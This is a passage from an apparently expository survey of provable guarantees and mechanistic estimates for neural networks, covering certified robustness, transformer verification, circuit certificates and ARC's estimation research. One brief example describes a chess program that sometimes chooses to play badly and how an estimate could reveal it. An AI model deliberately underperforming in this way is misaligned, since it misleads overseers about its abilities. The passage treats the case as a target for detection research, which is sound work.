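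A hash function is a closer comparison, because for inputs of a fixed length it is also a finite calculation that nobody can check exhaustively. ReLU networks can carry out any such calculation, so a method that found short proofs about every network would also find them about hash functions. This is a good reason not to expect a universal method. It is weaker evidence that trained networks lack short proofs, because cryptographers design hash functions to remove every usable pattern, while training favours networks that treat similar inputs alike.

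A few starting arrangements of the gas molecules would send them all into one corner, so it is false that a gas *always* spreads out. In the same way, a few inputs may make a network's small errors add up instead of cancelling out. A claim that the errors cancel out on every input would then be false, however good the proof technique, and only a claim about average performance could be true.

Proofs about networks also have an advantage over proofs about π because their bounds can be somewhat loose. A proof that a tenth of π's digits are zeros must show that the fraction converges to exactly one tenth. The attention proof works reasonably well with a limit of 5.67, three times the true value, because larger numbers lead by more than that. A loose bound becomes useless only when it exceeds the network's margin. But worst-case bounds grow faster with width and depth than typical errors do,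 so larger networks would need much wider margins, or more known structure, for the bounds to stay useful.

Gross and colleagues similarly speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors fail to build up across layers. They cite work on error correction in networks with random, untrained weights. Neither group has shown this for large trained networks. The direct measurements come from very small transformers, and the rest of the argument is by analogy.

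The measurements also show that it is risky to assume a remainder is random. Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values of similar size and repeated this 100 times. The largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The actual remainders gave 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so they had some structure. The errors were larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training data, in which a large maximum usually has more space below it, so errors there do less harm.

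### Changing the network

In the interview with Filan published in March 2025, Gross called randomness the biggest obstacle to longer-range proofs, but thought developers might remove it from the network instead of reasoning about it. He distinguished noise that does nothing useful from side effects of circuits that do useful work elsewhere.

Fine-tuning, a further round of training, might suppress idle noise. In the earlier example, shrinking each of the 10,000 contributions from 0.01 to 0.0001 would reduce the worst case from 100 to 1. Smaller reductions have more effect where errors multiply. Halving all four remainders in the attention table would cut the limit by a factor of 16, from 97 to about 6. The short proof would then do nearly as well as the one that multiplies out part of the product. The network's performance would probably not suffer, since Gross thought replacing the whole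 table with its dominant simple pattern slightly improved it.

Developers can't simply delete the side effects of useful circuits, so Gross proposed replacing cancellation that happens by luck with cancellation that follows a rule. His example is a large set of random vectors in a high-dimensional space. Almost all pairs are nearly at right angles, so the features they represent hardly interfere. Confirming this means checking every pair, and Gross said a much faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

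A designed set of vectors doesn't need that check. In 1,024 dimensions, one such set starts with the 1,024 vectors that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It adds 1,024 more whose entries are all +1/32 or −1/32, in a standard pattern (a Hadamard matrix) that puts them at right angles to each other. Any two of the 2,048 vectors are either at right angles or have an overlap of exactly 1/32, because the overlap between a vector of the first kind and one of the second is a single entry of the second vector. With 2,048 random vectors, someone would have to check about 2.1 million pairs, and the largest overlap would be around 0.16.

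Similarly, the modular addition networks' proved error limits would fall from between 0.41 and 0.60 to about 0.15 if their neurons were evenly spaced with exactly doubled phases.

Gross told Filan that he had not yet found anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. His optimism depends on changing the networks, so it contradicts ARC less than it seems to. He did not expect useful proofs for deployed models that were not trained to be easier to interpret, except proofs that essentially run the model and merge a few nearly identical inputs. Where the stakes are high enough to justify changing the model, he thought proofs had a chance, though they would take a lot of difficult work.

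Experiments will have to show whether fine-tuning can remove enough noise without damaging a capable model, and the noise-suppression projects appear to have published no results as of December 2026. The closest published work, *Interactions between crosscoder features*, changes only how the crosscoder is trained, not the language model's weights.

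## What can be guaranteed for large networks

As of December 2026, nobody has published a proof that usefully bounds how a leading language model behaves over all its inputs. Existing guarantees for larger networks are narrower. Many cover only inputs very close to one example. Others hold only with high probability, or apply to a network that developers have altered. Judging a guarantee requires knowing which inputs it covers, which property it establishes, whether it is certain or probabilistic, and whether it applies to the original network.

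### Networks trained to be verifiable

Ordinary training does nothing to make a network's bounds tight. Suppose a network computes 10x along one path and −9x along another, then adds the results. The output equals x, but interval propagation gives it a range 19 times as wide as that of x, because it bounds the two paths separately. A network that passes x through unchanged computes the same function, and its interval bound is exact.

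Certified training tends to produce networks that are easier to verify. At each step, the training program bounds the logits over a small neighbourhood of each example, usually with intervals, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst case within those bounds. A fast verifier can then prove local robustness for many inputs.

This greatly reduces accuracy. In 2024 Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported results for MTL-IBP, one of the stronger methods, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When every colour value could change by up to 2/255 (two brightness levels), the network classified 80% of unaltered test images correctly and was provably right under every such change for 63%. With changes of up to 8/255, these figures were 53% and 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of the same images correctly but have almost no provable robustness to changes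 of up to 8/255.

Another approach keeps every layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1, so the network cannot magnify the difference between two inputs, however many layers it has. One way to do this is to use weight matrices that rotate vectors without stretching them. When the input moves by a distance r, the vector of logits then moves by at most r, so the difference between any two logits changes by at most √2 × r. If the top logit leads the next by 2, no input change smaller than 2/√2, or about 1.41, can change the answer. Computing this guarantee for an input takes one run of the network.

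LipNeXt, a 2026 architecture of this kind, has versions with one to two billion parameters. But the limit on stretching makes it hard for a network to separate similar images that belong to different classes. An earlier design, LiResNet, correctly classified about 46% of test images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, and had a guarantee for 35%. The guarantee covered changes with a total (Euclidean) size of up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

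### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing requires no analysis of the weights. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give the general definition. If f is the original network, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the largest P[f(x + noise) = c].

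The usual noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every number of the input. Suppose the most common class has probability at least p, where p is above one half. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that g then gives the same answer for every change to x of Euclidean size less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

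Moving the input by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, the network gives the common answer on one side of a flat boundary and another answer on the other side, and the cloud moves straight towards the boundary. The probability of the common answer then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches R. Because this is the worst case for any network, the proof needs no information about f beyond p.

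Nobody knows p exactly, so the user estimates it. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 990 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 0.976, which gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.98, or about 0.99. Using the observed 99% as p would give 1.16, a larger radius than these runs justify. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, the radius would be only 1.23.

A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values, each between 0 and 1. A change of size 0.99 could move a single value almost from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, it would change every value by 0.0026, less than one brightness level.

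Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by running a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before the classifier. Their systems had hundreds of millions of parameters, far more than exact verifiers can usually handle on such images.

The guarantee applies to g, not to f, so the original network may still give a wrong answer after a tiny change to x. Getting the protection requires deploying the vote, which takes hundreds or thousands of runs per input, and accepting a small chance of a misleading result from the sampling.

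### Text classifiers and GPT-2

Most work on verifying language models concerns changes to embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts its tokens. A verifier can let every number in an embedding vary by up to ε, as it does with pixels. But changing a token in real text replaces its vector with another token's, and a small neighbourhood around the original vector may contain no other token's vector.

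Much recent progress comes from tighter bounds on attention. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, work on the products of uncertain numbers that attention requires. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, then

q × k ≤ q − k + 1, and q × k ≤ k − q + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, the first limit is 3 and the second is exact. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first limit is exact and the second is 3. The leading earlier method always used the first kind of limit. Liu and colleagues use the smaller of the two. They write the smaller of two numbers A and B as A − ReLU(A − B), which lets them apply the bounds that verifiers already have for ReLUs. They tested ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. The new bounds were clearly more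 precise on most of the 1,400 verification tasks.

A verifier that knows a separate range for each attention score can compute the worst possible softmax-weighted average exactly. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the worst case always occurs with every score at one end of its range, and that after sorting the tokens by how much they help or hurt, the verifier needs to check only one more combination than there are tokens. For 49 tokens, that is 50 combinations instead of 2⁴⁹.

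On small networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 16 image patches as tokens, this raised the share of certified images from 20% to 78% at ε = 0.03. On all ten digits, only 13% of images were certified, even at ε = 0.02. In a separate test on artificial attention problems, the certified share fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16, and to zero with 32 or more. The number of tokens isn't the only factor, since a 49-patch version of the zeros-and-ones network did better than the 16-patch one. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no bound based only on separate score ranges can improve on theirs, so a better verifier has to track how the scores depend on one another.

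Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this by writing the scores as polynomials in the same unknowns. They applied the method to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on inputs of eight tokens. For 45 of 50 inputs, they found that the most likely next token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates when every embedding number changed by up to 0.002. It stayed ahead of all other tokens in the vocabulary of about 50,000 for only 20 of the 50 inputs.

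These results are not complete proofs, because they rely on an estimate of the method's error. The method replaces the stack of layers with a linear approximation around the input. Zhang and colleagues estimate the approximation's maximum error by sampling and double it for safety. They searched for counterexamples in 450 tests across two models and found none, which is good evidence that the doubled estimate is usually large enough, but the true error could still exceed it somewhere. They also give a formula for a rigorous limit. On a small four-layer test model, that limit was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimates.

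The neighbourhood is also tiny. Zhang and colleagues put changes of 0.001 to 0.002 at 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token, so the only real text in such a region is the original eight tokens. The result covers sensitivity to small numerical disturbances, but not a user changing one word.

The results were worse for the larger GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues certified which token received the most attention in its second layer in 41% of cases, while an intensive search for failures found none in 91%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

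### Contexts of any length

A verifier for a transformer has more to do as the input gets longer. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, avoid this by studying state-space models, which read a text one token at a time and summarise it in a state of fixed size. Each number h in the state changes according to a rule of the form

new h = a × h + u,

where a and u depend on the latest tokens. Suppose a always lies between 0 and 0.9, and u between −0.1 and 0.1. If h starts at 0, it can never leave the range from −1 to 1, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. That one line of arithmetic covers a context of any length.

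It works because each number in the state changes independently of the others. Some models instead rotate pairs of numbers, which mixes them. Xie and Alanwar give an example that rotates a pair by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length at each step. The true state settles down, but the interval bounds grow by about 20% per step without limit, because each rotated box has to be enclosed in a larger upright one. Discs avoid the problem because a rotated disc fits exactly inside a disc of the same size.

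Xie and Alanwar derive certificates for models that keep the numbers separate and never use a negative *a*, including the Mamba architecture. The certificates apply to a document that follows any number of repetitions of a passage, and each copy may contain different changes. One allowed change is to move a word's embedding anywhere within a box that can extend to as many as eight near-synonyms. At full size, the box covers every combination of real substitutions.

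The models had to be trained for this purpose, with the new certificate as part of the training objective. Small models of a simple type called minGRU then stayed above 80% accuracy on unaltered text in every run, and the share of documents that could be certified was within a few percentage points of the share without any added context. Mamba models fell below 78% accuracy in two of three runs. A model can also become more robust by forgetting. On a task that required memory, only one setting kept both the certificates and most of the memory, and it limited how long the model could remember to twice the span the task needed.

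### Guarantees about circuits

The methods described so far guarantee properties of the network's output. Several projects since late 2025 instead prove theorems about circuits that researchers have found inside the network, though these theorems cover very different properties.

Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to reproduce the network's outputs. Let f be the network and f_C the same network with everything outside circuit C fixed at constant values, such as zero. The condition is

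‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within ε of the chosen example images.

To check the condition, the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the difference between the outputs of the network and a copy of the circuit, which are joined together and given the same input. The search starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the condition.

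They compared this with the same search guided by sampled inputs. On four image datasets, all of the proved circuits met the condition throughout the neighbourhood, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of the sampled circuits did. The proved circuits were 2% to 26% larger on average, and for CIFAR-10 each took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a fraction of a second for a sampled circuit.

Fixing the outside components at zero is somewhat arbitrary, so a second guarantee lets them take any values they could have on some input in a region. A search that removes components one at a time can stop at a circuit that could still be made smaller by removing several at once. In one of Hadad and colleagues' examples, three components compute y, x and x, and the output is their exclusive-or, which equals y. Removing either copy of x alone changes the output, but removing both doesn't. The search can't stop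 at a circuit like this if it requires both guarantees over regions where adding components can only make the combined condition easier to meet.

The verifier has to analyse the full network along with the circuit, so this method can't be used on networks that are too large to verify. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* tests only small image networks, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes both this approach and compact proofs as still limited to small models.

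Anani and colleagues can handle larger ones because they guarantee something else. Circuit-finding programs start from a set of examples, and changing a few examples can change the circuit. Anani and colleagues run such a program on 1,000 random subsets, deleting each example with probability d. They keep a component only if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the resulting circuits. The guarantee covers up to

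r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d

insertions, deletions or replacements of examples, rounded down. With d = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1.17, so it covers one edit.

With probability dʳ, random deletion removes all r edited examples, leaving the program with the same input it would have had without the edits. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − dʳ, and the formula ensures that the share stays above one half. This proves, with 99.9% confidence, that an included component can't become a certified exclusion. It doesn't quite prove the stronger conclusion that Anani and colleagues state, that the decision to include the component stays the same. Suppose a program includes a component unless one particular new example is present. Adding that example lowers the component's share from 100% to 60%, which is still a majority but is below the 95% threshold, so the method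 would now leave the component undecided.

The theorem also doesn't show that the circuit explains the network, because a program that ignored its examples and always returned the same wrong circuit would be perfectly stable. The evidence that stable circuits are better is experimental. On ImageNet, networks restricted to the certified circuits recognised the relevant class 95% of the time using 34% of the components, compared with 83% of the time using 70% of the components for the ordinary circuits. On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of the ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

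Zhang and colleagues certify the behaviour of individual attention heads. It helps that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The first and third add up to at least 0.7, so the second can be at most 0.3, and the first token always gets the most attention. If the weights were considered separately, the first and second could both be 0.5.

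Earlier researchers identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that attend to a repeated name. Across 60 prompts, Zhang and colleagues proved that one of these heads kept its main target under every embedding change of up to 0.0005. They could prove the same for the other head on only one prompt. In the first layer, these proofs don't depend on sampled errors and the proven bounds are close to the upper limits set by attacks, so the difference probably reflects the heads themselves. An explanation based on particular prompts can therefore group together heads that behave quite differently when the embeddings change slightly.

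Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, modified a network until an exact proof became possible. The network's task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani started with a model the size of GPT-2 small, replaced the softmax and the activation function with piecewise-linear versions, and removed the layers that rescale activations. Somani then replaced an attention head with a short program that selects tokens by identity and position. The final circuit has three connections, from the embedding through the first MLP layer and the program to the logits.

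A verifier using exact fractions proved that the circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Running the circuit on those prompts would establish nearly the same thing. The proof also shows that the choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final residual vector. There are infinitely many such changes, but they are not new prompts. Somani found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

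The unaltered parts of the model could also do the task another way. Without the two attention heads that Somani first selected, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. So the proved circuit is neither the only mechanism nor the original one. Somani had tried to find exact circuits without building them, but small ones kept failing on a few new prompts. On a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that passed a test on 512 new prompts used all 144 attention heads.

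### BlockCert

*BlockCert* works with larger language models, up to Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion parameters. For each transformer block, it produces a stand-in and a certificate that records how far the stand-in's outputs differ from the block's. Anyone can rerun the calculation and use a digital fingerprint of the files to confirm that the files haven't changed.

In the experiments, the stand-in has the same architecture as the block and a direct copy of its weights. The two differ only because another program runs the same calculation slightly differently. The certificates therefore show that the copying worked well. Although the word "extraction" suggests a simpler account of what the block does, they don't reduce it to an algorithm that anyone could understand or reason about more easily.

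The errors were measured on a fixed list of prompts. For TinyLlama, these were four short prompts totalling 90 tokens and a harder set of ten totalling 251. A model made entirely of stand-ins predicted the harder set almost exactly as well as the original, and the errors were similar on both sets. These results are encouraging, but the certified errors don't cover any input outside the lists.

*BlockCert* proves only a general theorem, which Lean has checked. The theorem takes a limit on each stand-in's error over all inputs, multiplies it by the Lipschitz constant of every later block, and adds up the results. Nobody has proved such limits for TinyLlama. *BlockCert* instead uses the largest errors on the listed prompts.

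Even if those measured errors were true limits, the resulting limit for the whole model would be far too loose to be useful, and slightly better estimates wouldn't fix that. For the five blocks that *BlockCert* analyses in detail, the limits on magnification range from 160,000 to 600,000. An error of 0.01 that passed through just two blocks, with limits of 160,000 and 490,000, could grow to about 800 million, whereas the largest error measured in the stitched-together model was 2.13. In another experiment, a deliberate change to block 15 grew by only about a factor of ten through the six remaining blocks.

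### Proofs built from crosscoders

Gross described to Filan a way to build a proof from an explanation that researchers can produce automatically. It starts with a crosscoder, which rebuilds a token's residual vectors at all layers from one short list of active features.

The proof would run as follows:

1. Run the model on every item in a dataset and record which features are active on each token, and how strongly.
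2. Calculate what the model's loss or accuracy would be if the crosscoder were perfect, by turning the recorded features into last-layer vectors and then into logits.
3. Turn the same features into first-layer vectors and compare them with the model's true embeddings. The largest difference, ε, limits the encoding error at the start.
4. Bound how much an error of size ε can grow as it passes through the network.
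5. Bound how much the features affect one another on the way, so that the proof can treat each feature separately instead of each item.

The first step takes a lot of computation, but like training the crosscoder, it is part of finding the proof and doesn't count towards its length. The checker would still need the recorded features for every item, but it could save computation by skipping the layers in between.

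That saving depends on the last step. Nonlinear layers mix features, so a proof can't follow each one through the network separately, as it could if features only added up. Gross therefore proposes checking pairs. At each neuron, the proof would bound how much each other feature could disturb the strongest one. This takes roughly the computation of one run multiplied by the square of the number of features. With 10,000 features, that is equivalent to 100 million runs, so the proof would be shorter than brute force only for a dataset with well over 100 million items.

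Considering features in pairs is a compromise. Adding up each feature's separate error would take less computation, but with 100 features active at once, the proof would have to treat 99 of them as errors at full strength. Where three or four features interact, the proof would have to consider triples or larger groups, which would make it longer.

When Gross spoke to Filan, this was still a plan. A later paper on feature interactions that Gross worked on reports non-vacuous bounds for a single MLP layer, but none for a whole model. Even a completed proof would cover only the items in the encoded dataset. Gross mentions that encoding only a random sample would take less computation, but the guarantee would then be probabilistic.

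### How the guarantees compare

In the table, "certain" means certain in exact arithmetic. Most of the programs round their numbers, and George and colleagues point out that a deployed system may not run the same network that the verifier analysed.

| Method | Inputs covered | Property | Certain or probabilistic | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | small neighbourhoods of single images | same class | certain | specially trained |
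| Lipschitz-bounded layers | neighbourhoods whose size depends on the lead | same class | certain | specially built |
| Randomized smoothing | neighbourhoods of single inputs | same class | probabilistic, often 99.9% | a noise-averaged version |
| Liu and colleagues; Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | small changes to embeddings or pixels | same class | certain | original, but small |
| Zhang and colleagues, first-layer attention | tiny embedding changes, eight tokens in GPT-2 | same token gets most attention | certain | original |
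| Zhang and colleagues, next token | tiny embedding changes, eight tokens | same prediction | depends on a sampled error estimate | original |
| Xie and Alanwar | any number of copies of a perturbed passage | same class | certain | small state-space models, best if specially trained |
| Hadad and colleagues | small neighbourhoods of example images | circuit's outputs match the network's | certain | original, but small |
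| Anani and colleagues | edits to the set of examples | component doesn't switch between in and out | probabilistic, 99.9% | original, up to GPT-2 small |
| Somani | 1,280 listed prompts | right quotation mark, even with small internal changes | certain | altered |
| *BlockCert* | listed prompts only | stand-in's outputs match the block's | measured, not proved | original, up to three billion parameters |
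| Crosscoder proofs | every item in an encoded dataset | limit on loss or accuracy | certain if completed | original; no useful bound yet for a whole model |

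## Replacing proofs with estimates that can be revised

A proof has to allow for thousands of small errors all adding up in the same direction, unless someone has shown that they can't. If we instead assume that the errors are independent until there is evidence against it, we can estimate that they mostly cancel. If we then learn that half of them always have the same sign, we have to revise the estimate.

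ARC, which doubts that worst-case proofs can scale to large networks, has built its research on estimates of this kind. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there is a general method for making them. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, so that the average of a product is the product of the averages:

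E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

ARC gives a small example of how presuming independence can produce a wrong estimate. Take the formula "(p and q) and (q and r)", where each letter is true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying these gives an estimate of 1/16. But both brackets contain q, and the formula is true only when all three letters are, which happens 1/8 of the time. Pointing out the shared q corrects the estimate.

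ARC first called the reasoning behind such an estimate a heuristic argument or heuristic explanation, and now prefers the term mechanistic estimate. Gabriel Wu, while visiting ARC, produced one for the transformer that picks the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof, but approximates the error terms that the proof bounds. ARC reports that the results came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds did. Unlike those bounds, however, an estimate may be higher than the true accuracy.

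### Counting surprise in bits

A proof's length and tightness give some idea of how much understanding went into it. For estimates, ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures both things in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correctly predicted coin flip carries one. The total is

surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

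The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, that is, the times something in it "just worked out". The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit has two halves that each use all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

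| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate is false only when both its inputs are false, so with random inputs it is true three-quarters of the time. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit and reduces the surprise of the outputs to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits.

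The two halves have 15 pairs of corresponding positions. In the first layer, exactly one position in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. This makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of "true" to 0.78125. Describing the pattern takes 15 bits and removes barely more than that elsewhere in the count.

Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This adds seven bits, one for each pair of gates. Together, the patterns imply that one half always computes the opposite of the other, so the output has the form "A or not A", which is always true. The explanation leaves no remaining surprise and is also a proof.

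The third row of the table shows why searching for explanations through small improvements can fail. The pattern of NOT gates is most of the answer, but it hardly changes the total until someone finds the rest.

ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. In this example, ARC knows that no further structure exists, apart from flukes, because it chose one half of the circuit at random and made the other half by negating a copy of the first. The best explanation need not be a proof. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, ARC expects that nobody can do better than treating the output as random.

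### Doing no worse than sampling

Since 2025 ARC has mostly used a more practical test, which is whether an estimate beats random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a developer runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well, given a short explanation of the network's structure. In symbols, for every kind of network M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, some explanation π gives

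E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

Here x is a random input, and π may be about as long as the list of weights but not much longer. G may use about as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network, and the right-hand side is the squared error of sampling with that many runs. For ε = 0.01, G has to be as accurate as sampling with 10,000 runs.

The remaining letter, c, stands for a randomly chosen question about the network. Without c, π could simply contain the answer. Because the explanation has to work for many questions that aren't known in advance, it must describe the network itself.

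ARC hopes an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If an explanation shows the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate that probability directly, while measuring the three conditions separately takes a few million.

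At other times there is little structure to use. ARC imagines a network that reads 100 bits but depends on only ten of them, and that by pure chance outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations of those ten bits. The explanation can identify the ten relevant bits, but the estimator still has to try the combinations. If it has time for only half of them, it will do just slightly better than sampling.

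The principle's third condition is that G be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. It means roughly that G deduces its answer from the network's structure and doesn't generalise from examples. Suppose the explanation so far suggests an average output of 0, and G tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation suggests that the other inputs behave like these. As a rule of thumb, ARC counts an estimator as mechanistic if it avoids random sampling. The central conjecture needs this condition because sampling trivially matches itself, but researchers have to judge for themselves whether an estimator meets it.

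People may be unable to read these explanations. ARC expects them to be as large as the network and written in a formal language for an algorithm to use. Christiano, now ARC's executive director, describes what this would mean for a chess program that sometimes chose to play badly, in a discussion under his *Returning to ARC* (2026). No output would contain the word "trying", but the estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where the program wasn't trying, because the explanation would have to include whatever mechanism makes trying lead to wins.

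The explanation π also differs greatly from a verifier's certificate, because a checker rejects a false certificate, whereas ARC doesn't require G to check whether π is true. ARC instead wants a program to build π alongside training, taking about as long as training does, and wants a proof that the resulting estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training. ARC adds that some useful facts have no short check. If a training procedure tried many sets of weights and kept an extremely unlucky one, a program that monitored training could report this, but G would have to accept the report without checking it. The program that writes the explanation therefore becomes part of what would be called the trusted base in a proof system.

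### Wide networks with random weights

In May 2026 ARC published its first full result of this kind in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The networks consist only of MLP layers with random, untrained weights, and their inputs are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The task is to estimate the average output of a particular network from its weights, without running it.

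Their method, cumulant propagation, starts from the cumulants of the inputs, which are statistics that summarize a distribution, and works out the cumulants for each layer in turn. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

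The two-input network ReLU(x − y) + y is a simple example. If x and y are random and uniform between 0 and 1, then x − y has mean 0 and variance 1/6. If x − y were Gaussian, its ReLU would average √(1/6)/√(2π), or about 0.1629. Adding 0.5, the mean of y, gives an estimate of 0.6629 for the average output, while the true value is 0.6667. The third cumulant of x − y is 0 and the fourth is −1/60, and the standard correction for the fourth raises the estimate to 0.6669. Each further cumulant describes the shape of the distribution more closely.

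In a network with many neurons, the method must also track how groups of neurons vary together. With n neurons per layer, there are about nᴷ cumulants of order K, so tracking higher orders soon takes a lot of computation. But the error falls like 1/nᴷ, so the estimates are more accurate for wider networks.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that for networks of width n with any fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of about n when the network is wide enough. The theorem requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n², and it covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It bounds the average error over random weights and doesn't bound the error for any single network.

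The experiments used ReLU networks. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, notes in a footnote that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in actual running time because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

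The most relevant results for safety concern rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that a neuron seldom crosses, and used an algorithm to estimate how often the neuron crosses it. Given enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error stayed below 30% for events a hundred times rarer.

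A further experiment shows that the method's accuracy depends heavily on finding the right structure. A neuron's correlations with other neurons shrink as the network gets wider, but its correlation with itself doesn't, so terms in which the same neuron appears more than once need special treatment. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues removed that treatment, the error stopped falling with width and the method no longer matched sampling.

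Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks as they get deeper, on narrow networks when the required precision is high, or on trained networks. The last case matters most. Training can make a few particular higher-order cumulants important, and a method that keeps only the low orders will miss them. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would update the explanation after each step of training so that it records which cumulants to follow.

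### A contest on random networks

To improve its methods, ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, which runs such contests. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the networks' average outputs within a fixed number of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, although ARC expects the best possible algorithm not to use sampling.

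In the first phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. jamesrahenry, an entrant who finished 133rd of 311, describes another team's test that replaced every approximation in the standard formulas with the true value. Even then, the formulas would have placed only about fifth. jamesrahenry also measured the depth at which sampling overtakes the formulas, which rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024.

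The organisers therefore made the second-phase networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, and the order reversed. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry that ranked about tenth in September 2026. It used cumulant propagation, with code written by Claude, and beat sampling by a factor of about 200.

Some of the gains came from patterns nobody can explain. 504aldo roughly halved the error by reconstructing part of the fourth-order cumulants from the covariances, using one fitted number per layer, and says it is an open question why this works. In the first phase, two teams independently found that multiplying the formulas' answer by about 0.992 made it three times better, again for no known reason. These tricks are useful, but ARC wants estimates deduced from structure, and a contest scored on accuracy rewards a fitted constant just as much as a deduced estimate.

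Submissions closed on 17 October, and the final results of both phases appear to be unpublished as of December 2026. The second phase already shows that cumulant propagation can work in a 16-layer network if the network is wide enough. But the contest offers no evidence about trained networks, because every network in it had random weights.

### Trained networks with ten to 432 weights

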